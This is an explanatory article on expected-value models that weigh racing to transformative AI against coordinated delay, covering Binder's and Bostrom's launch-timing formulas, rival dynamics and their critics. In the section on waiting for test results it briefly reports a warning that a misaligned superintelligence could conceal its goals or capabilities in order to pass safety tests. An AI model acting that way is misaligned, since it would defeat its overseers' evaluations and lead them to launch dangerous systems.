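# Expected-value models of racing to advanced AI versus coordinated delay

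## The choice between racing and delay, and the simplest calculation

Expected-value models of racing and delay compare a fast route to advanced artificial intelligence with a slower one that its developers agree on. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 500 euros has an expected value of 5 euros. The models concern transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might cure most diseases, but it might also kill or permanently disempower humanity. Building it sooner brings the benefits sooner but may leave less time to make it safe. The models quantify both effects to find which speed has the higher expected value.

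The choice between racing to advanced AI and delaying it was for a long time a question mostly for philosophers and a few economists. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces their successors. Two months later, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord does not limit how fast they develop.

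### A race, a pause, a speed limit, a joint project

In a race, each developer or state moves as fast as it thinks best for itself, given what its rivals do. Even a careful laboratory may hurry because it worries about safety, if a careless rival is three months behind. In a coordinated delay, developers or states jointly move slower than they would when racing. Proposals for such a delay differ considerably in what participants would have to do.

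A pause stops work at the frontier for some period. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explains that much depends on who imposes it. If a leading developer pauses alone, it uses up its lead, and the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and an international prohibition longer still. But an international prohibition may become permanent, or, if enforcement is loose, development may continue in secret and in the states least willing to cooperate.

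A speed limit lets work continue at a reduced rate. In one version, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Another version caps the risk each company runs, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quotes the group's example figure of 1% existential risk per company per month and sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each version. To enforce the nine-month lag, the regulator must know which model the researchers are using. The risk cap requires it to know how much risk each company runs, which is much harder to determine.

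In a joint project, states pool their efforts to develop AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand found such a project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms matter to the supply of advanced chips. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Members would invest in the project and ban all frontier training runs outside it. The project would not necessarily be slow, but its members could choose a pace without fear of each other. China is not among the proposed founders, so a race with Chinese developers could continue.

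### What goes into a model

A modeller comparing these courses of action needs an arrival date for the AI, a catastrophe probability that depends on that date, a value for success, a cost of waiting, and an account of how rivals respond. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing or launching advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Most modellers assume that it falls as safety research proceeds. The rate of safety progress is the proportion by which it falls with each year of waiting. Gan says that every promise of a safe slowdown depends on this rate, but nobody has measured it.

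Danger that builds up over time can be described by a hazard, which is the rate per month or year at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%, where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred.

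Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence distinguished state risk from step risk, and nearly all later models use the distinction. State risk is danger that accrues for as long as the world stays in some condition, like the chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. Step risk is danger incurred by moving to a new condition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Waiting adds state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to learn something. AI development carries both kinds, since a powerful model already in use can do harm on any day, while training a stronger one is a step with unknown results. If the work slows down, the same steps are spread over more months, which adds days of exposure between them. A delay in which nobody does safety research would therefore be a pure loss in a model like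 Gan's.

A further complication is overhang, the chips and methods that accumulate during a pause and make progress faster once it ends. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. After a year's pause, the laboratory has four times as many chips, so it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow the research path it would otherwise have taken. The rest is free for safety work. But if the laboratory goes back to using half of its computing power to make models more capable, its research runs at twice the speed it would have had at the same stage without the pause. Whether an overhang leads to extra safety work or faster progress therefore depends on the rule in force after the pause.

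Three things count against waiting. The first is the background danger just described. The second is the discount rate, the proportion by which a benefit loses value for each year it is postponed. At 1% a year, a cure that arrives in fifty years counts for about 60% of the same cure today. Some people think this pure discounting is indefensible where lives are concerned, and set the rate to zero. The third is that people die while they wait, and how much weight this gets depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting standard, only the interests of people who exist now matter, while an impersonal standard includes everyone who might ever exist, even those who will never be born if humanity dies out.

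Models account for rivals using the concept of an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Two laboratories that both race can be in equilibrium even if each would prefer that both slowed down, because a laboratory that slows down alone simply loses the race.

### The waiting rule

In 2021 Binder published a very small model of the problem that leaves out rivals. Bostrom describes it as a trade-off between accumulated background risk and the one-off risk of superintelligence. A single decider can build superintelligence at any time, and until then humanity faces a constant hazard of extinction from other causes. If the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, it removes all other dangers and humanity achieves its potential. If not, everyone dies. The decider wants only to maximise the chance of the good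 outcome.

Write T for the launch date in years from now, d for the yearly loss from waiting, p0 for the catastrophe probability of a launch today and k for the rate of safety progress. The chance of reaching year T unharmed is exp(−dT). The catastrophe probability of a launch in that year is p0 × exp(−kT). The quantity to maximise is then

exp(−dT) × (1 − p0 × exp(−kT)).

Consider a decider who could launch now at risk p and wonders about waiting slightly longer. Waiting costs a proportion d of everything at stake. It also lowers the catastrophe probability at a rate of k × p a year, which raises the chance of success, 1 − p, in the proportion k × p / (1 − p). As long as the gain exceeds the loss, waiting pays. Setting the two equal gives k × p = d × (1 − p), and so the best risk at launch is

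p* = d / (d + k).

If today's risk, p0, is at or below p*, the decider should launch at once. Otherwise the best date is T* = (1/k) × ln(p0 / p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. In that case, p0 affects only how long the risk takes to fall to p*, so a pessimist and an optimist who agree about d and k should launch at the same level of risk, though the pessimist should wait longer to reach it.

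The best launch date does not depend on the value of success. That value multiplies the whole expression, so doubling it, or multiplying it by a trillion, leaves the date unchanged. This surprises people who expect the size of an enormous future to decide the question. Size starts to matter once life before the launch has a value of its own that a failed launch would destroy. Bostrom's 2026 model adds this, among other things.

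As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that safety research lowers the risk by 5% of its current level each year. If d is a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, then p* is 0.001/0.051, about 2%, and the launch should come after about 65 years. If d is ordinary human mortality at 2.5% a year, then p* is 0.025/0.075, about 33%, and the launch should come after about 8 years. The 2.5% is 1/40, because Bostrom assumes that an average person alive today has 40 years left, based on a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30.

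The table gives the answers at other rates of safety progress, still with a 50% risk today.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Extinction hazard of 0.1% a year | Mortality of 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | wait 170 years, launch at 9% risk | launch now at 50% risk |
| 5% a year | wait 65 years, launch at 2% risk | wait 8 years, launch at 33% risk |
| 10% a year | wait 39 years, launch at 1% risk | wait 9 years, launch at 20% risk |
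| 20% a year | wait 23 years, launch at 0.5% risk | wait 7.5 years, launch at 11% risk |

In the mortality column, the wait hardly changes between 5% and 20%, while the risk at launch falls by two thirds. At 1% there is no wait, because research that slow does not save enough people to make up for those who die in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50%, some delay is worthwhile under the rule only if k is larger than d.

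The table also assumes that each year removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the early years remove the most. Nobody has verified this. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also starts from a 50% risk, which it offers as a very uncertain guess, but has the risk fall in a straight line by about one percentage point a year, so that the problem takes some fifty years to solve. In the same calculation, a decision-maker worried about background extinction would then wait the full fifty years, until the risk reaches zero. One who counts deaths among the living would launch immediately, because the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%, which is less than the 2.5% lost by waiting. The straight line is hard to believe at its lower end, because it makes reducing the risk from 2% to 1% as easy as reducing it from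 50% to 49%. But the first few years matter most to anyone in a hurry, and for those years the evidence for a curve is no better than the evidence for a line.

Binder's assumptions also guarantee that launching is eventually the right choice. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity is certain to go extinct eventually without superintelligence, so launching at some point is better than never launching, however small the chance of survival. Someone who thinks people could bring the other dangers close to zero by themselves, with better diplomacy and vaccines, has no reason to accept that conclusion.

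### Whose loss counts

Both worked examples use the same facts about AI and differ only in the loss they assign to waiting, which depends on the standard of value. The impersonal standard favors launching after 65 years, which gives humanity a 92% chance of the good ending, against 50% for a launch today. But at a death rate of 2.5% a year, four fifths of the people now alive would have died by then, and any one of them would have about a 19% chance of living to benefit. The person-affecting standard favors launching after 8 years, which raises that personal chance to 54%, only slightly above the 50% from launching today. Humanity's chance of the good ending would then be 66%, more than a quarter lower than with the 65-year wait.

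The classic statement of the impersonal case, which Bostrom made in 2003, begins as an argument for haste. The local supercluster of galaxies holds around 10^13 stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. The number would be far larger if minds could run on computers. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would therefore seem to have strong reason to hurry.

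Bostrom then argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total value and extinction would lose all of it. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. As a rough check, 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

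This result depends on several assumptions. Value has to add up across people, so that twice as many good lives are about twice as good. A life has to count the same whenever it occurs, which rules out all but mild discounting. Possible people have to count along with actual ones. Large-scale settlement of space has to be feasible, and delay must only postpone it. Without the last assumption, the ten-million-year figure no longer holds, because humanity would not survive that long with a background extinction hazard of even 0.1% a year. The impersonal calculation above therefore counts the extinction hazard as the loss from waiting and ignores the value lost by leaving stars unused. If unused stars were the only loss, at roughly one billionth of the total value a year, then under the rule, humanity would wait about 340 years and launch at a risk of two in a hundred million.

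The size of the background hazard matters less than one might think. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord: about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks combined, about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and the same for climate change. Risks of this kind come to roughly 0.3% per century, or 0.003% per year, which doubles the wait to about 130 years. The strongest reason for a higher estimate is future technology, above all engineered biology, which could give many people the means of mass killing. An aligned superintelligence might help contain that danger.

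Discounting has a bigger effect. Add a pure discount rate of 1% a year to the extinction hazard of 0.1%, and the best launch moves from year 65 to about year 20, at a risk of 18%. At 3% it comes after five years, sooner than in the mortality case. An impatient person who cares about all future generations thus ends up in much the same place as a patient one who cares only about the living. (In this small model discounting can only bring the launch forward, because life before the launch has no value in it. Bostrom's 2026 model gives it some, and there discounting can push the other way.)

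Bostrom also considered the person-affecting standard in the same 2003 argument. He thought that someone who held it should put more weight on speed, because people alive now will benefit only if the technology comes within their lifetimes. Its defenders can say that nobody is wronged by never being born. Critics can reply that the calculation ignores a child born three years into the wait, although she will be just as real as anyone else by the launch. Many people find both standards appealing and would want a date somewhere in between, but there is no formula for weighing eight billion actual people against trillions of possible ones.

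### Adding rivals

Binder noted that a real decider, such as a government, cares about its own survival, which is more at risk each year than humanity's. If the government's yearly chance of not surviving is 1% and safety progress is 5% a year, its own interests favor launching after 22 years at a risk of 17%, long before the risk reaches the 2% that would be best for humanity. Binder added that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, if it brought the risk below the level a selfish government accepts but not below the level that is good for everyone. But a government that would otherwise have launched at 17% a few years later does less harm by launching now at 10%, so the technique backfires only if those years would have been put to good use, for instance to agree on a treaty.

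Fear of a rival works in the same way but much more strongly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rival states whose chance of building an aligned AGI rises with the time they spend on safety research, from almost zero if they launch immediately towards certainty if they wait indefinitely. The paper leaves the best launch date to later work, but the waiting rule gives a rough idea. If a state regards a rival's launch as a total loss, the yearly chance of being overtaken adds to d. With a 50% risk today, 5% safety progress and 0.1% background hazard, a 4.9% yearly chance of being overtaken is enough to make the state launch immediately. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both launch at a 50% risk of catastrophe, though both would do better if they could trust each other to wait. Models of competing laboratories cover this situation in detail.

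An agreement to delay is the obvious remedy for racing, but an attempt to reach one may fail. Let q be the probability that it succeeds. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 60% under racing, 80% if the attempt succeeds and 55% if it fails. The average chance of survival from trying is then 0.80q + 0.55(1 − q), which exceeds 0.60 when q is above 20%. In general, the break-even value of q is the amount by which a failed attempt lowers the chance of survival compared with racing, divided by the difference in that chance between success and failure. Here that is 5 percentage points divided by 25.

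This calculation depends on failure being worse than never having tried. If it were no worse, any chance of success would justify the attempt. Bostrom lists many ways a bungled pause could do harm: development shifts to less regulated places or into military hands, an overhang builds up and makes the later advance more explosive, or the campaign for a pause provokes AI companies into closing ranks and pushing safety researchers aside. If such effects reduced the chance of survival after a failed attempt to 40%, the break-even chance of success would rise to 50%. It would also be 50% if the chance of survival stayed at 55% after failure but was only 65% after success. People who disagree about whether to seek a treaty may agree on how likely it is but differ on the chances of survival after success and after failure.

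The calculation should also include the losses from delay. Suppose that racing means launching now and that a successful agreement postpones the launch by eight years. With an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the required chance of reaching an agreement stays close to 20%. If we instead count deaths among people now alive, at 2.5% a year, the 80% falls to about 65%, and the attempt needs a nearly 50% chance of success. For a two-year delay, it needs only 24%. With these inputs, short agreements are defensible on either standard, and the disagreement is about long ones.

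Survival is still a crude measure, because it counts every world in which humanity survives as equally good, and states care who is in charge. Suppose a state is sure to win a race, with a 60% chance of survival, and considers a world shaped by its rival half as good as one shaped by itself. An agreement raises the chance of survival to 80% but gives the rival an even chance of setting the terms. The average value of a surviving world then falls to 0.75, so the agreement is worth 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, the same as racing. Fear of tyranny can shift the comparison either way. Someone who expects the winner of a race to rule as a tyrant will value racing less, but the agreement loses value for anyone who expects the policing of a ban to end in tyranny, another item on Bostrom's list.

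Many who favour racing mainly fear that an adversary will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) replies that it is far from obvious that the winner of a race would gain one. He adds that the fear is an equally good reason to cooperate, since an agreement that holds also prevents the adversary from gaining that advantage. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the agreement holds. A party that keeps to an agreement while the other cheats may be worse off than if it had raced, and the chance of this happening depends on how well it can monitor the other side. The calculation above treated q as a fixed number, but it depends largely on what the parties do.

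## Bostrom's 2026 model of launch timing for people alive today

The waiting rule gives no value to life before the launch and doesn't specify how much harm a year of delay does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom supplies both values from the point of view of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that served its makers' goals could find cures for disease and old age, so the harm of a year's delay is the deaths that occur during it. Bostrom compares a launch to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. Such a patient may accept a high risk or wait a while for a better surgeon, but cannot wait forever.

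### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch permanently lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

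For the general case, let m0 be yearly mortality before a launch and m1 yearly mortality after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is twice as good as it is now, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%. If people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure, the break-even risk falls to 33%, or to 67% if life is also twice as good. The 97% result therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that ageing is curable and that everyone gets the cure.

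The test also has only two outcomes, long life and death. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make an even higher chance of misalignment tolerable. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper worried instead that a launch might leave many people alive in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If every failure led to such a future, and it were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would drop to 49%.

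### The best date

Few people who want a delay want it to last forever, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Safety research now lowers the catastrophe probability by a fixed proportion g each year, starting from p0. In continuous time this is a rate of r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 5% a year means r = 0.0513. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

(1 − exp(−m0 × t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × exp(−r × t)) / m1

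more years. The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

This is the waiting rule with mortality as the yearly loss, except for the m1 in the numerator. The m1 is there because a person who waits a year also gets to live that year, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize.

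If the risk today is 50% and safety progress cuts it by 5% a year, p* is 0.0243/0.0763, or 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 774, but a planner who follows the model still accepts a 32% chance of killing everyone. The planner would lose little by waiting longer. A launch after 20 years, when the risk is 18%, still gives about 713 years, more than a launch today.

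The table gives a selection of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
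| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the paper has 14.3 years. A commenter who reran the model spotted the misprint, and the formula does give 31.4.)

Very slow safety progress leads to an early launch because waiting reduces the risk too little, and very fast progress does so because the risk soon becomes low enough. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, p* is 69%, so waiting would lose more lives than it saves. Waiting is worthwhile only if progress exceeds about 2.3% a year. At 10%, p* is 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. At 90%, the planner waits for the risk to fall to 1%, which takes only 20 months. Someone who expects very fast safety progress and someone who expects almost none might therefore agree on a launch within two years, the first at a risk of 1% and the second at 50%.

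The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With a constant mortality of 0.8%, the launch in the example would come after about 27 years, at a risk of 12%. That is too long a wait, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The best launch date is between 9 and 27 years away.

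### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. He discounts future years at 3% a year, assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, and values each additional year less the more years a person has.

| Risk today and yearly safety progress | Years of life only | With a 3% discount rate | With life twice as good after launch | With diminishing value of extra years |
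|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | now | 29 years | now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting by itself postpones the launch, the opposite of its effect in the waiting rule. Most of the years gained from a successful launch are in the distant future, while the years lost in a failed one are near. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33 years today, and the 40 ordinary years shrink to 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%, so a moderately impatient person would turn down a launch with even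 odds of success.

The better life would be after the launch, the sooner the planner should launch, but only up to a point. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, the planner should wait about 3.6 years even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because a better life after launch increases the loss from a failed launch and the loss from delay in the same proportion. Quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of impatience. If life is equally good before and after, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 and then 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same changes shorten the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 and then 5.7 years, since an impatient person also wants the better life to start soon.

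Bostrom also accounts for the diminishing value of extra years, pointing out that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double the time they have left. He values x discounted and quality-adjusted years at x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means more caution. His γ of 0.26, typical of estimates in health economics, makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. This moves the launch by a year or two in the middle of the table, and with a 50% risk and 10% progress the planner still launches at a 21% risk. The caution is mild, and economists developed it for decisions about health care, so nobody knows whether it describes how people value centuries. Jones's model of economic growth, covered in the next section, is highly sensitive to this kind of curvature.

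### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

All of these calculations assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety research advances steadily. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers can work only on weaker systems and on theory. Once AGI exists, they can examine it in restricted environments, change it, and use it for safety research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at the start of Phase 2, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. This removes nearly half of the risk in the first 1.3 years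 and less than a quarter of what remains over the next five.

If AGI were ready today, the best pause under this schedule would be 3.6 months for a 5% risk, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. If AGI is five years away and safety progress in the meantime is 5% a year, the best pause is 9 months for a risk that starts at 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 2.2 years for 80%.

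Most of these numbers follow from the schedule. Progress slows down after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the planner usually launches at one of those points. The best pause therefore tends to last as long as the productive period, whose length Bostrom chose. If the second stretch of fast progress lasted three years instead of one, the best pause for a 50% risk would also be two years longer. His argument that time is worth more once the real system exists is plausible, but how much more and for how long are guesses.

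Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1, build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch, which is 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been ready. The risk at launch is 26%, compared with 20% if the planner took the full five years and then paused for the same time. With a starting risk of 80%, the option to shorten Phase 1 does not change the launch date. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI and then slowing down before deploying it.

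In this calculation, rushing Phase 1 loses only the safety work that is skipped, and the burst in Phase 2 is just as productive as it would have been after five years of preparation. If a developer in this example rushes to AGI and then cannot pause, it will launch at a 50% risk, whereas the risk on the slower schedule would have been 39% even without a pause. Anyone who doubts that the pause will happen therefore has much less reason to rush.

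Mortality may change around the time AGI arrives. If more capable AI makes war or engineered disease more likely and doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the best pause for a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to under seven months. If an effective treatment for ageing appears first, the best pause for an 80% risk grows from 6.3 years to 18, and to 34 if people discount at 1.5% instead of 3%. Expecting such a treatment would also lengthen the best pause, because people's prospects without superintelligence would improve at once.

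One commenter on the forum version complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case. The paper varies safety progress, discounting and attitudes to risk in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend life substantially in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Replying to a different comment, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that it has been slow so far. The complaint has force because medicine could make a difference without defeating ageing. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% progress, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years would lengthen the wait from 9 years to 19 and lower the risk at launch from 32% to 18%.

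### Waiting for test results

In Bostrom's last model, the planner does not know how dangerous the system is. When AGI becomes available, the probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so the tests catch very dangerous systems more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. After each result, the planner revises the probabilities and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

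The best launch date now depends on the test results. If AGI is ready today and safety progress follows the schedule above, systems that start at a 1% risk launch after an average of 1.4 years, and those that start at 99% after an average of 8.9 years. Compared with the best fixed date, testing postpones the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In a variant where the third stretch of safety work goes faster, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%. The planner is better off in both cases, though by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gain to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive.

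The tests work only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to conceal its goals or its intelligence, and he sees early signs of such awareness in present systems. He directs the warning at Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, but it also applies here. If misaligned systems learned to pass the tests, a planner who trusted the results would launch early in the cases that called for a long delay. Bostrom notes that the tests are also worthless if the people in charge intend to launch regardless of the results.

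### The young and the old

Forty years is the average remaining lifespan, so a launch date based on it suits few people exactly. With a 50% risk and 5% progress, the formula gives a wait of about 15 years for someone with 60 years left and an immediate launch for someone with 10. These results understate the difference, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a launch. Her risk of dying during a ten-year wait is less than 1%, while a launch today might kill her immediately.

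People with hard lives also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than the healthy and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best date for everyone becomes earlier. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their relative youth doesn't give them a reason to wait longer.

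The launch date instead moves much later for those who believe that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, because the old then have little at stake while the young could lose the years that everyone should have. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks that it roughly cancels out, since the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

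### People who do not exist yet

The model's catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people see these as very different. The first would almost certainly end humanity, while the second would leave some 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that ordinary people want the world not to end and their children to have happy lives, and that a count of life-years leaves out these wishes.

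Bostrom answered that the wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for future work. He added that he regards the person-affecting standard as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and studies it separately to see what it implies. Only someone who is indifferent to whether anyone lives after them should therefore adopt his break-even risks as their own limit.

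Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the standard was too weak to be worth studying in this way, because any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. His point holds for the go/no-go test, under which people with 40 years left would have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, and spend far more on present amenities than on problems such as nuclear waste. Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but said they are far from indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive could finish their lives happily.

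Another commenter tested how concern for future generations would change the results. He kept Bostrom's model but supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch for people alive today comes after 8 months, at a risk of 19%, and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6%. Under this assumption, every delay in Bostrom's basic table is at least four years. The method is crude, because people make the full sacrifice even where safety research achieves nothing and the delay is wasted. Still, this is the most damaging of these criticisms to the use of the model as an argument for haste, because people alive today lose so little by waiting a few more years that even modest concern for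 their descendants is enough to justify the delay.

Haggstrom is angrier, and considers the restriction to existing people a convenient excuse that lets Bostrom promote haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for a later date that may never come. Bostrom's wording gives this criticism some support. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he writes only that this "becomes plausible". Neither sentence mentions the ethical standard behind the claim.

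Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. The 95% figure comes from Bostrom's results, but it requires that safety research make almost no progress and that distant years count as much as near ones. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, a planner facing a 95% risk would never launch. The 20% figure is harder to dismiss because many versions of the model lead to launches at about that risk.

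Haggstrom's strongest objection is about consent rather than the numbers. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Bostrom never asks whether humanity has given its own. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Some people would die waiting for that majority, and they would not have consented to the delay either. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a few companies are not entitled to accept a risk for everybody just because a patient may accept it for himself.

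### Nobody sets the date alone

Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In his model, a planner with no rivals chooses the launch date and gets it. In reality, many parties with different goals influence the date. An attempt to slow AI down may also do harm in ways unrelated to the date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen of these, including research moving to places where it is done less carefully and the overhang described in the previous section.

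Several dangers concern the campaign for a pause. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people will be less inclined to listen next time. The campaign may draw attention to the military value of AI and so intensify the race, and some of its supporters may turn to violence. Other dangers arise once a pause is in force. If it comes too early, it will seem pointless and use up the public's patience. Regulators may demand paperwork that does nothing for safety, and the parties to a treaty may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A recession could follow, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what they have. If computers keep improving during the pause, ordinary machines may eventually be able to run dangerous systems, and then no government could control them.

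A pause may also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off the plunge into cold water, but it can also happen without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, they will always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He also mentions a possible benefit, which is that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list doesn't establish whether a pause is worth attempting.

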